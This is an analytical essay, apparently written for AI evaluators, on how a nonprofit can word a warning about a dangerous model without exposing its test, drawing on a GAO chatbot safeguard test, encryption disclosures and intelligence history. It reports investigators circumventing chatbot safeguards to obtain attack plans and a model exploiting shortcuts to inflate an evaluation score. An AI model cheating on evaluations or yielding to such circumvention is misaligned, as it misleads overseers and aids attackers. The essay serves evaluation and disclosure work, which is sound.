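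The letters keep a would-be attacker from learning which chatbot to ask for which plan. They also stop readers from ranking the companies. The data could not support a ranking, because GAO gave each platform only one of the two scenarios, and ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran each test once. Customers can't find out which product did what, but that matters less than it did when the UK institute withheld the names of five models, because the safeguards failed on all four of these platforms and GAO named them all.

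GAO was more open about how it checked the plans. It used research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It also asked the experts which parts of the plans it could safely verify. One of them commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department, ABC News reports. That description lets readers judge whether the expert would know if a bomb would work, without revealing anything about the bomb.

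#### The companies' replies

The report includes comments from all four companies, so readers can compare the accusations with the replies. Each company said it had improved its product since the tests, which were about six months old when the report came out. FedScoop reports that Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, which it said carried less risk and had different moderation rules, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026).

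Raw Story also reports the companies' most serious objection, that GAO had no control group to show whether people could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO concedes on its website that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A second team with only a search engine could have tested that claim, and publishing how long the team took would not have helped an attacker. The objection concerns the study's design, not secrecy, but readers of a heavily redacted report can't easily tell whether something was left out of the study or only out of the report. An evaluator should therefore state separately what it did but is withholding and what it never did.

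In a discussion with GAO, one company sorted more than 300 of the agency's prompts by the response they got. Walsh said about a third drew harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections to something less harmful. If these fractions are exact, they account for every prompt and leave none for the dangerous answers. Either the fractions are rough or the company didn't consider those answers dangerous, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the exchanges.

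#### How the press told it

In *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, Dille (2026) wrote that the safeguards "failed" to prevent the plans. In *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) wrote that investigators "could bypass" the safeguards. *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of 11 outlets, found the same division in the coverage as a whole. GAO had used both descriptions. Its report says that the investigators circumvented the safeguards, and Walsh told reporters that the safeguards "didn't work."

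"Failed" and "bypassed" are both accurate, but "failed" can suggest that the safeguards did nothing, and "bypassed" that getting past them took an expert. GAO had a more informative fact to lead with: its investigators got past every platform's safeguards in less than half a day. An evaluator that says in its first sentence how much effort was needed leaves less for headline writers to decide.

Journalists also filled in details that GAO had left vague. GAO said only that its tests took place in spring 2026, but ABC News put them in April and Raw Story in May. FedScoop described both grid plans as drone attacks, although GAO's table shows one with a drone and one with firearms. These errors are small, but the public relies mostly on such accounts. The evaluator should give harmless details, such as dates, exactly.

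### What each audience needs

The developer needs enough detail to find the fault and to contest the finding. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sets out what one large developer considers a useful evaluation report. It should state:

- what kind of claim it makes: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how models compare
- what skills or behavior the tasks test
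- which model the evaluator tested, with which settings, tools and safeguards
- how much time, money and how many attempts the evaluator allowed
- how the evaluator drew out the model's full ability
- how it checked for anything that could distort the result, such as contamination, refusals, or a model that cheats or deliberately underperforms

OpenAI makes all this subject to security and confidentiality, but the nonprofit could answer nearly every point without revealing any test questions. The last point is probably the most useful. OpenAI's example is METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured in human working time. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Reporting such a correction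 shows that an evaluator looked for its own mistakes. Letting a tested company define a good report carries some risk, since a long list gives it many ways to call a report incomplete, but this list includes little that a careful evaluator wouldn't record anyway.

A regulator needs grounds it can defend and a confidential way to receive them. The law now provides several such channels, but most are for reporting harm that has already happened. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, and the Act exempts the reports from the state's public-records law. But its definition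 of an incident covers events such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, not a score of 83 on a test. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers incidents and gives developers 72 hours to report them.

In California, the Act protects the developer's employees who work on these risks if they tell the state attorney general that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The nonprofit's researchers don't work for the developer, so they would have to write to officials without that protection.

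The European Union comes closest to having a channel for the nonprofit's finding. Its AI Act also requires developers to report serious incidents, and it lets a panel of independent scientists send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The panel can do this when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. An alert must give facts and reasons, and the Commission can then do its own evaluation of the model. The nonprofit can't issue an alert, but it could try to persuade the panel to issue one. The AI Office also runs an encrypted tool that lets people who work with a model's developer report anonymously.

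California's officials may pass a confidential report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The nonprofit should therefore leave out of the regulator's version anything that would be dangerous for those recipients to have.

The public needs much less detail. It needs to know which model the warning is about, how sure the evaluator is, what the developer says, and why it can't see the rest.

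### One finding in three versions

Suppose the nonprofit tested the model with the developer's safety filters switched off, and that two biologists from outside the organization have read everything. The version for the developer might read:

> From November 9 to 13 we tested the build you sent us on 100 questions about laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, with web search and your safety filters off. It answered 83 correctly. Before the test, we had set 70 correct answers as the danger threshold. The answers to 30 of the questions are in standard textbooks, and the model got 55 of the other 70 right. We think there is a roughly even chance (about 50%) that the model could give serious help to someone making such a weapon. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because we have tried the test on only 50 harmless models, and it wrongly flagged two of them. We have not tested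 your filters, and we ask for access to do so before the release on December 4. The annex contains the model's full answers to ten questions that we will not use again. We are withholding the other 90 questions because training on them would spoil a retest. Two outside biologists have read all 100.

The nonprofit cut the 90 questions, the prompts and the scoring rules, since the rules show what a right answer must contain. It also cut the biologists' names to protect them from pressure. It kept the ten answers in the developer's version because the developer can't build a filter against something it has never seen. Those answers reveal their questions, so the nonprofit treats those ten questions as no longer usable for testing.

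The version for the regulator might read:

> We ask you to delay the release of this model, due on December 4, by one month so that someone can test its safety filters. With the filters off, the model correctly answered 83 of our 100 questions about laboratory work relevant to biological weapons, 30 of which have textbook answers. Before the test, we set 70 correct answers as the danger threshold. In earlier trials the test flagged 8 of 10 dangerous models and 2 of 50 harmless ones. We think there is about a 50% chance that the model could give serious help to someone making such a weapon. We have moderate confidence in this estimate, and a trial on more harmless models could raise or lower it. The developer says its filters will block such answers. A foundation that favors slower AI development pays a third of our costs. We are withholding the questions, because a developer could train on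 them, and the model's answers, because they could help an attacker. Two outside biologists have read both, and the developer has seen ten of the questions. Your staff may read both at our office.

The regulator has to weigh the warning, so this version adds the hit rate and the awkward fact about funding. It leaves out the annex because an official can defend a delay without keeping hazardous text in a government file. It also leaves out all the test settings except the filters. The omitted settings are harmless, and the nonprofit would send them if the regulator asked.

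The version for the public might read:

> An AI model due for release on December 4 may be able to help people make biological weapons. We put the chance at about 50%, but we have tried our test on only 60 other models, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. The model scored 83 out of 100, and we had decided beforehand to treat any score above 70 as a warning sign. We ran the test without the safety filters the developer plans to use. The developer says the filters would stop the model from giving this help, but we don't know whether they would. We have asked for a one-month delay. A third of our money comes from a foundation that wants AI to develop more slowly. We are withholding the test questions because a developer could train a model to fail them without making it safer, and the model's answers because they could help an attacker. Two outside biologists have read both, the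 developer has seen ten of the questions, and the regulator can see them all. We will publish the harmless questions after we retest the model.

A real version would open by naming the model and its developer. GAO could reasonably hide which chatbot produced which plan, because anyone could already use all four. The nonprofit's model isn't out yet, so its name is very useful to customers and legislators but of little use to an attacker. If the developer releases it unchanged, attackers will also know from the name which model to target, which is a reason to finish the argument before December 4.

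The public version leaves out the figures for textbook answers and for the earlier trials only to keep it short. The nonprofit should put them in a technical note that anyone can download, so that readers don't think it is keeping them secret. The score, the threshold, the 50% estimate, the doubt about that estimate and the untested filters appear in all three versions. People will compare the versions, and somebody hostile may also use any differences to try to work out what the nonprofit has hidden.

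## Checking what the published version still reveals

Removing a secret from a text can leave clues behind. A developer that wants to know how the nonprofit tested its model can work backwards from the warning, asking which methods would have led someone to write those exact words. The nonprofit should try this itself before it releases its three versions.

### How a reader works backwards

The developer can use Bayes' rule on the text of a warning, just as the regulator used it on the warning itself. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that one of its employees is informing the nonprofit. The public version gives a release date, December 4, that the developer has not announced. A nonprofit with an informant might have a 90% chance of knowing that date, and one without an informant a 10% chance. The developer should now put the chance of an informant at about 69%, and it will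 probably start looking for one. If the nonprofit heard the date from a customer, the developer will suspect innocent people.

Precise figures can also reveal the method. A score of 83 out of 100 shows that the nonprofit used a list of questions rather than another method, such as measuring the model's internal activity. Exact dates can reveal more, because the developer keeps records of what people ask its models. If the warning says "from November 9 to 13", the developer can search the records from those days. The identities of the people who have seen the evidence can also give it away. If the developer learns that one of the two outside biologists studies viruses, it can guess what some of the questions are about.

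Readers can also learn from what is missing if they know what the issuer normally includes. If the nonprofit had printed sample questions with five earlier warnings but not with the sixth, readers would conclude that the sixth test was different in some way. Advice is often the most revealing part, because it has to be specific to be useful. If the nonprofit tells the developer to strengthen its filters against one laboratory technique, the developer learns which technique the test covered.

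A detail in a warning reveals something about the detection method only if the evaluator would have written something else after using a different method. For example, an evaluator that never publishes sample questions reveals nothing by leaving them out. Evaluators can therefore reveal less by using the same format for every warning and choosing that format before they have anything to hide.

### The Berlin discotheque bombing

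On April 5, 1986, a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman and wounded more than 200 people at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American troops. Nine days later, American aircraft bombed Libya, and President Ronald Reagan went on television to justify the raid. He said that Tripoli had sent orders to its embassy in East Berlin on March 25 to attack Americans. On April 4, he said, the embassy told Tripoli the attack would come the next morning, and afterwards it reported a great success. He called the evidence "direct," "precise" and "irrefutable."

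Reagan did not say that American intelligence had intercepted these three messages, but he gave the sender, recipient, gist and approximate date of each. Libyan officials could infer the interception, look up the messages and see which code had carried them. According to later press accounts, Libya changed its codes and the Americans lost the source.

The damage may have spread beyond Libya. Greg Miller of The Washington Post reported in *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020) that Libya used cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. Iran knew that Libya used the company's machines and grew more worried about its own. Similarly, if an evaluator uses one method on several developers, a careless warning about one model can expose the method to all the developers.

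Reagan's dates probably persuaded few skeptics, who had no way to check them, but Libya could check them because it had the messages. The nonprofit's exact test dates have the same problem, since only the developer can check them.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

In December 2026 the US government warned of a danger but revealed very little about it. Outsiders published detailed guesses within hours.

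The danger concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, messages and software updates secure. Much of the internet relies on two older families of methods: RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which depends on a different hard problem. Governments and companies were already replacing both with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

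#### What officials and companies said

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" this move. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's explanation that AI companies had privately told the government about new findings that affect how secure some of today's encryption is. The NSA counted these discoveries as part of "a significant threat."

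The agency sounded calmer in a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. In the statement, which the NSA posted the same day, the three bodies wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." None of them named the affected methods.

Eight companies endorsed the faster move that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* also quotes a mathematician who was surprised to see such a warning from the NSA.

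Many readers assumed that the NSA was referring to papers on a theoretical attack that Anthropic had published two days earlier. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the NSA meant a separate discovery. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid." Whitehouse would not name the affected methods or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He said his agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. He also said that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

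Whitehouse's statement meant that a second government had said the discovery was real. How much this strengthens the claim depends on whether British experts had checked the mathematics or only heard about it, which he did not make clear in these remarks.

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement posted by Anthropic (2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics," had always existed and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

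Part of this was already public. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the Financial Times had reported the two labs' role two days earlier.

#### What outsiders guessed

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, published the most influential guess on the day of the first warning. In Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the conclusion is that elliptic curves of the common 256-bit size are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." The NSA had not said so. Valsorda worked it out mainly from the advice that the agency gave to system operators:

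- The NSA told operators to look for several methods it does not approve, including every elliptic curve except two larger ones. The list therefore covered the 256-bit curves.
- RSA was not on the list, and the NSA accepted RSA with large keys, or a 384-bit curve, as a stopgap.
- The NSA allowed a combination of old and new encryption that it had previously advised against, apparently because it was the quickest upgrade available.
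- The news came from AI companies, and nobody mentioned progress in building quantum computers. Valsorda inferred that the attack ran on ordinary ones.

The computer scientist Steve Bellovin wrote in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggested AI had made no progress on factoring. He also raised the possibility that AI had proved factoring to be hard, which shows that an omission can have very different explanations.

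Others doubted that the list was a clue at all. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that the NSA typically recommends only one method in each broad family, so a method can be missing from its approved list without being insecure. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that none of the listed methods was previously approved for national security systems. If the NSA would have published much the same list without any discovery, readers can infer little from it about what the discovery was. The sudden approval of a combination that the NSA used to discourage is better evidence because it was a change, but it mainly shows that the NSA was in a hurry.

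People who had been told the secret also fed the speculation. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal." He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected, which conflicts with Valsorda's reading. Prince may have known more than Valsorda, or may only have been cautious. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) says Prince later walked back his remarks and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. By then he had already revealed that there was a briefing and how seriously he took it.

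The guesses soon became more specific. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that a widely used 256-bit curve was "broken," with the warning that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Cook, 2026) repeats a rumor, circulating by December 6, that these curves offer about 85 bits of security where experts had assumed 128. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so if the rumor is true, an attack needs trillions of times less computing than experts assumed, though it would still need a great deal.

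If the rumored figures are right, the NSA's recommended 384-bit curve would be about as strong as a 256-bit curve was supposed to be. The match makes the rumor look convincing, but it may be a coincidence, because the NSA had approved the 384-bit curve before this warning.

All of this remains guesswork. As of December 6, neither the government nor the companies had named the affected methods or said whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*).

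Even the reassurances narrowed the possibilities. Whitehouse ruled out Anthropic's published papers. On December 5 the two companies ruled out the post-quantum standards and ordinary software bugs. They also disclosed that two teams had found such weaknesses separately, so a rival lab could infer that the search is worth trying.

#### Did silence cause the panic?

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, makes the fullest case against the secrecy. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, issued one short statement late on December 3, which named no methods and did not seem to address the private discoveries. As Soghoian understood it, academic experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy. That left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information. Soghoian fears that frightened organizations will replace their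 encryption too fast, which costs more than a planned change and can take important systems down.

People were confused. Johnson describes online fears that banks and much of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin plunged, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official who felt the need to say that people "don't need to hoard food."

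It is less clear how much of this came from the silence. Caputo and colleagues date the peak of the speculation to the week before the NSA's warning, when rumors about AI and encryption were already spreading. Bitcoin also relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so if Valsorda is right, a full disclosure might have made Bitcoin's price fall further.

There is a strong case for delaying publication of how the attack works. Developers can often fix a software bug within days, but replacing a mathematical method across the internet takes years, and in the meantime anyone with the resources could use a published attack. Naming the affected method would be less dangerous, though attackers would still learn where to look.

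The companies' own argument weakens the case for a long delay. They wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs." If a foreign lab is likely to find the same flaws soon, secrecy gains little time, and defenders need to know quickly which systems to replace first. Naming the method would also have helped anyone who couldn't replace everything at once. Withholding it hid little from specialists if Valsorda guessed correctly, but if he guessed wrong, some organizations are now replacing the wrong systems.

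The officials' clearest mistake was to hold back reassurance that would have revealed little. By December 5 they and the companies had said that the discovery was separate from Anthropic's papers, that the new standards were unaffected and that ordinary people faced no immediate threat. They could probably have said all of this in one place on December 2. Instead, readers had to reconcile "immediately accelerate" with "no immediate and widespread threat," while Britain kept its own 2030 deadline for the most important systems. Valsorda noticed that the second phrase left open a threat that was immediate but not widespread.

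The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carried a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that the NSA is considering security clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive cryptography, and a first look for itself at any significant findings. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic had done so since October. The companies had refused to give exact dates for their discoveries, but a reader can now guess that Anthropic made its own by October. The NSA might have had another reason to ask for the pause, though.

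### What repeated scores reveal

A test score is also a clue, and a developer that gets many scores on the same private questions can learn something from each. Suppose the nonprofit agrees to score every version of the model that the developer sends, using the same 100 questions and the same danger threshold of 70. The developer sends 20 versions that are all equally dangerous, each with a 76% chance of answering any question correctly. By luck alone the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 68, and the developer can release that version as safe. (This somewhat overstates the effect, because versions of one model tend to miss the same questions.)

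Keeping whatever lowers the score can make the score inaccurate, even if the developer never sees a question or intends to cheat. If the developer also uses earlier scores to design each new version, the error can grow much faster. For 1,000 models chosen in advance and tested on 10,000 questions, luck would rarely move any score by more than 2 or 3 percentage points. When each model can depend on all the earlier scores, the error can be on the order of √(number of models ÷ number of questions), or about 32 points here.

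#### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, presents a defense for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many models and watch a public ranking. The organizer publishes a new score only when it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old score, so entrants learn nothing from small changes in score, which are mostly luck.

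For a dangerous ability, the "best" score is the lowest. With a step of 5 points, the nonprofit would publish the following:

| Version | Score on the private questions | Score published |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 85 |
| B | 81 | 85 |
| C | 78 | 80 |
| D | 84 | 80 |

Version B's score is no more than 5 points below 85, so the published score stays the same. Version C's score is more than 5 points below 85, so the nonprofit publishes it, rounded to 80.

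Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable step, the published score probably stays close to the true score of the best version so far, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. With *n* questions and *k* versions, the error is at most about

constant × (log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3)

The number of versions appears only inside a logarithm, so it has little effect on the error. With 10,000 questions and a step of 5 points, their more detailed formula gives a 95% probability that the error is at most about 14 points after ten versions, or about 16 after 1,000.

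With the nonprofit's 100 questions and ten versions, the same formula gives an error limit of about 92 points, which is too high to be useful. Actual errors would usually be far smaller, but a small evaluator can't rely on the theorem to guarantee that.

The table also shows a more serious problem, which is that the published score doesn't change for version D, even though D is the most dangerous of the four. This is harmless in a competition, where only the best entry counts, but a developer might release version D and cite the published score of 80. An evaluator that uses the Ladder should state which version each published score belongs to and warn separately about any release candidate above the danger threshold.

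#### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another defense in *The reusable holdout* (2015). It uses two sets of similar questions, one that the developer may see and one that stays private. The evaluator scores each version on both. If the scores agree to within a threshold, the evaluator reports only the score on the shared set, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the private one. If they disagree, it reports the private score with a little random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the developer can't tell exactly where it lies. After a fixed number of these noisy reports, the evaluator has to write new private questions.

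Suppose a large evaluator has 1,000 questions in each set, a threshold of 10 points and a budget of five. If a version scores 62% on the shared questions and 65% on the private ones, the evaluator reports 62%. The developer then trains another version to fail the shared questions, which the developer can see. That version scores 30% on the shared questions and 64% on the private ones. The evaluator reports 64%, plus or minus the noise, and has four such reports left.

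The number of private questions needed is roughly in proportion to

log(*m*) × √*B* ÷ (error allowed)²

where *m* is the number of scores requested and *B* is the budget. Going from 1,000 requests to a million only doubles the number of questions, but halving the error quadruples it. Dwork and colleagues also ran a simulation on pure noise, in which no method could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who kept consulting an ordinary private set ended up with an apparent accuracy of about 63%. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

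The method works only if the shared questions are a fair sample of the same subject. The nonprofit's harmless synthetic questions would not work, because a model might score differently on them for innocent reasons. Both defenses also depend on the developer learning about the private questions only through the scores, so neither helps if the developer can read those questions in its own records.

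With only 100 questions, the nonprofit is better off limiting the results it gives out. It could offer one retest of one release candidate, on questions it has not used before, and report only whether the score is above 70. A pass or fail result has two possible values instead of the 101 for a score out of 100, so it reveals much less. The regulator can still have the exact score.

### A check before release

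The nonprofit can't judge its own draft, because people who know a secret find it hard to tell which sentences give it away. It should ask an outsider who knows the field, but not the detection method, to try to work out the method from the draft.

The outsider should have what a hostile reader would have, including all three versions of the warning, the nonprofit's earlier reports and whatever its staff have published. The developer also has its own records, so the nonprofit should give the outsider a substitute for them, such as a list of the dates when it used the model.

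Before and after reading the draft, the outsider writes down the possible detection methods and gives each a probability. The change in probabilities measures how much the draft reveals. If the outsider gave the right method 60% beforehand, most of the secret could already be guessed from the nonprofit's reputation, and rewriting the draft will not help much. If the figure rises from 20% to 70%, the outsider should point to the sentences that raised it.

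For the nonprofit's drafts, the result might look like this:

| Detail in the draft | What the developer could learn | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing took place "from November 9 to 13" | Which of its records contain the questions | Write "in November" |
| The release date, if the developer has not announced it | That an employee may be informing the nonprofit | Say where the date came from, or leave it out |
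| The questions concern laboratory work relevant to biological weapons | The general subject | Keep it, because the warning would be useless without it |
| 30 of the questions have textbook answers | Roughly how hard the test is | Keep it, because it weakens the evidence and readers deserve to know |
| The ten full answers in the developer's annex | How the nonprofit words its questions | Keep them, but have different people write the next set |

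As before, facts that count against the warning stay in, in vaguer words if they expose the method.

The outsider should also write down how serious they think the danger is and what they would do about it the next morning. This is meant to catch the opposite problem, where readers infer something false and alarming. An outsider who did this with the NSA's statements on December 1 might have asked whether the statements referred to Anthropic's papers and whether it was still safe to use a bank's website. The agencies could have answered both questions before publishing.

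A revised draft needs a new outsider, since the first one's guesses would draw on what they learned from the earlier draft. An AI model could do some of the guessing cheaply, as long as it runs on the nonprofit's own computers and the draft never reaches the developer being accused.

If the outsider guesses the method, the draft reveals it. Even if the outsider fails, a developer may still figure out the method from the draft, given complete records and several weeks, which is another reason to have replacement questions ready before publishing.

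## Finding second evidence that can be shown

However carefully the nonprofit words its warning, readers still have to trust a test they can't see. The nonprofit can reduce how much trust it needs by finding second evidence, meaning true evidence for the same conclusion from a method it is willing to show. Intelligence services have often done this, but they have also told cover stories, which are false accounts of where information came from. Histories of intelligence tend to mix the two because services often used both in one operation. The difference matters a great deal to an evaluator because an audience can check second evidence, while a cover story works only if nobody checks it.

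### The Zimmermann telegram

In January 1917 Arthur Zimmermann, Germany's foreign minister, secretly offered Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the First World War. Mexico would receive money and could take back Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British codebreakers in an office called Room 40 read most of the message and saw that it might bring the Americans into the war.

*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the NSA's journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, explains why Britain couldn't just give the telegram to the United States. Germany would change its codes if it learned about Room 40, Britain's codebreaking office. Britain also didn't want Washington to know that it was reading American traffic. Berlin had sent the message over an American diplomatic line because Britain had cut Germany's Atlantic cable. The British text also had gaps, which might make it look doubtful.

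A second copy solved all of these problems. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City by commercial telegraph, using an older code because the embassy in Mexico didn't have the new one. Room 40 could read almost all of the older code. A British contact in the Mexico City telegraph office supplied a copy, which filled the gaps and let Britain say that it had obtained the message in Mexico. Publishing the text might still reveal that Britain could read the older code, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001* describes that code as one the British were ready to "sacrifice."

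The US ambassador in London then advised President Woodrow Wilson, in a message reproduced on the teaching site DocsTeach, that the US government could probably get the coded text of the telegram from the cable office in Washington. Officials found it there, and a member of the American embassy in London deciphered it with keys from Room 40. Wilson could truthfully say that his own people had obtained and deciphered the telegram, which weakened the argument that Britain had forged it. Zimmermann soon admitted that he had written it.

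The evidence was genuine, but it came with a false story about how it was obtained. Britain did have a copy from Mexico, and used it to hide from the ambassador how it had first read the telegram. The American government told the public that it had obtained the telegram itself and could say no more without endangering lives.

In April officials in Berlin investigated the leak and wrongly blamed a traitor. The published text was dated January 19, when the embassy in Washington forwarded the telegram. The officials reasoned that if the Americans had broken the newer code, the text would have been dated January 16, when Berlin sent it. They also reasoned that if the Americans had broken the older code, they would have published the serial number and the ambassador's signature to make the telegram more convincing. Publishing the details that would have persuaded skeptics would therefore also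 have exposed the codebreakers.

The investigators also noted that 12 embassy officials had access to the file and worked out which of them had been alone with it. All of them were innocent. If the nonprofit hinted at an informant to hide a technical method, the developer's employees could come under the same suspicion.

### Ultra and the staged sightings

In the Second World War, the Allies used the name Ultra for intelligence from the most important enemy ciphers, which British codebreakers read at Bletchley Park. Harry Hinsley worked there and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. His *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) describes how commanders hid the source when they attacked ships supplying German and Italian forces in North Africa.

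The British knew from Ultra when a ship would sail. Before attacking it, they sent an aircraft or submarine to a place where the crew would see the ship, without telling the crew why. The crew radioed a sighting report, which the enemy intercepted, and the attack began only after that. Hinsley said the Germans and Italians came to believe that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft. He gave these numbers while answering a question at a talk, so they may be rough.

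These sightings were real second evidence, because crews had seen the ships and their reports alone would have justified an attack. The deception was to make the enemy think the sightings had come first.

In the Atlantic, the British used Ultra to steer convoys around German submarines, so they had to explain why more submarines were finding fewer convoys. They told their pilots to lie, if captured and interrogated, and say that British radar could detect a submerged submarine hundreds of miles away. German investigators blamed the radar because their cipher experts insisted that the codes were safe.

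Protecting Ultra also limited how the Allies could use it. A British-American agreement (U.S. Department of Defense, 1943) made it "essential that its origin be disguised" when anyone acted on even the less sensitive decrypts. Presumably some ships got through because commanders couldn't arrange a sighting in time.

#### Why historians reject the Coventry story

The best-known story about a sacrifice made to protect Ultra is false. German bombers killed 507 civilians in the English city of Coventry on the night of November 14, 1940. Many people believe that Prime Minister Winston Churchill knew the target beforehand and let the city be bombed to keep the codebreaking secret. In *Myth*, McIver (2002) traces the claim to three books from the 1970s, the first of which was *The Ultra Secret*, by a former air force officer.

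Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, went through the government records and found that decrypts on November 12 showed a big raid was coming, but not where. Air intelligence listed five possible targets, all in London or the southeast. A captured German pilot had named Coventry and Birmingham, but he had given later dates, and analysts doubted him. Churchill expected the bombers over London and spent the night on the roof of the Air Ministry waiting for them.

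When German radio beams revealed the target, the British air force sent bombers against the airfields in France and fighters over Coventry, and fire engines came from nearby towns. Hinsley's earlier lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), also finds no basis for claims that Ultra helped during the German bombing campaign that winter.

So Coventry is no precedent for staying silent about a danger to protect a test. The story shows what people are ready to believe about an organization once they learn it kept a secret. An evaluator that delays a warning while it looks for second evidence should record what it knew and when, in case someone later accuses it of letting people come to harm.

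### Two sets of photographs of Cuba

In April 1961 the CIA sent Cuban exiles to bomb Cuba's airfields before the Bay of Pigs invasion, in planes painted to look like those of the Cuban air force. One pilot flew to Miami and claimed to be a Cuban defector who had attacked his own base. To support his story, the agency had rubbed dirt on the plane's markings and shot holes in it. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, knew nothing of the operation and held up photographs of the planes at the UN as evidence that the United States was not involved. The photographs exposed the cover story because the supposed defector's plane had a metal nose and Cuba's had plastic ones, according to the CIA's *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*.

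Eighteen months later, Stevenson was back at the UN with the U-2 photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, refused to look at them. "One who has lied once will not be believed a second time," Zorin said, according to Time's *United Nations*.

Zorin would probably have found another reason if he hadn't had that one. The new photographs persuaded many other governments anyway, and Stevenson offered anyone interested a closer look. The earlier lie did limited damage because nobody had to take Stevenson's word for what the new photographs showed. If a nonprofit's next warning rested on another secret test, people would have to take the nonprofit's word for what the test showed.

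Showing the photographs gave away relatively little because, as Harrington notes, the Soviets already knew about the U-2 and what it could do. The photographs also kept attention away from Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet officer who was spying for the West. In an interview published by George Washington University, the CIA missile analyst Sidney Graybeal said that Penkovsky had supplied manuals on how crews operated the missiles in the field. Analysts could use those manuals to judge how soon a site would be ready.

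However, the manuals didn't show that there were missiles in Cuba. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, told SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Penkovsky knew nothing of the Soviet leader's plans. Stevenson could therefore leave Penkovsky out without weakening the public case. The nonprofit should likewise separate the evidence that proves the danger from the evidence that only helped its staff understand it.

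### Parallel construction

Police sometimes use second evidence to hide the first from a court, a practice known as parallel construction. Suppose an intelligence agency overhears that a truck will carry drugs along a certain road and tells the police where to wait. They follow the truck until the driver commits a minor traffic offense, stop it, and bring a dog that smells the drugs. The police report begins with the traffic offense and leaves out the tip.

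In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed on tips from intercepts, informants and phone records in this way. The unit told agents to keep its role out of their reports and testimony. Officials defended the practice as legal and long established. Their argument was reasonable, because the drugs really were in the truck and police have always protected informants.

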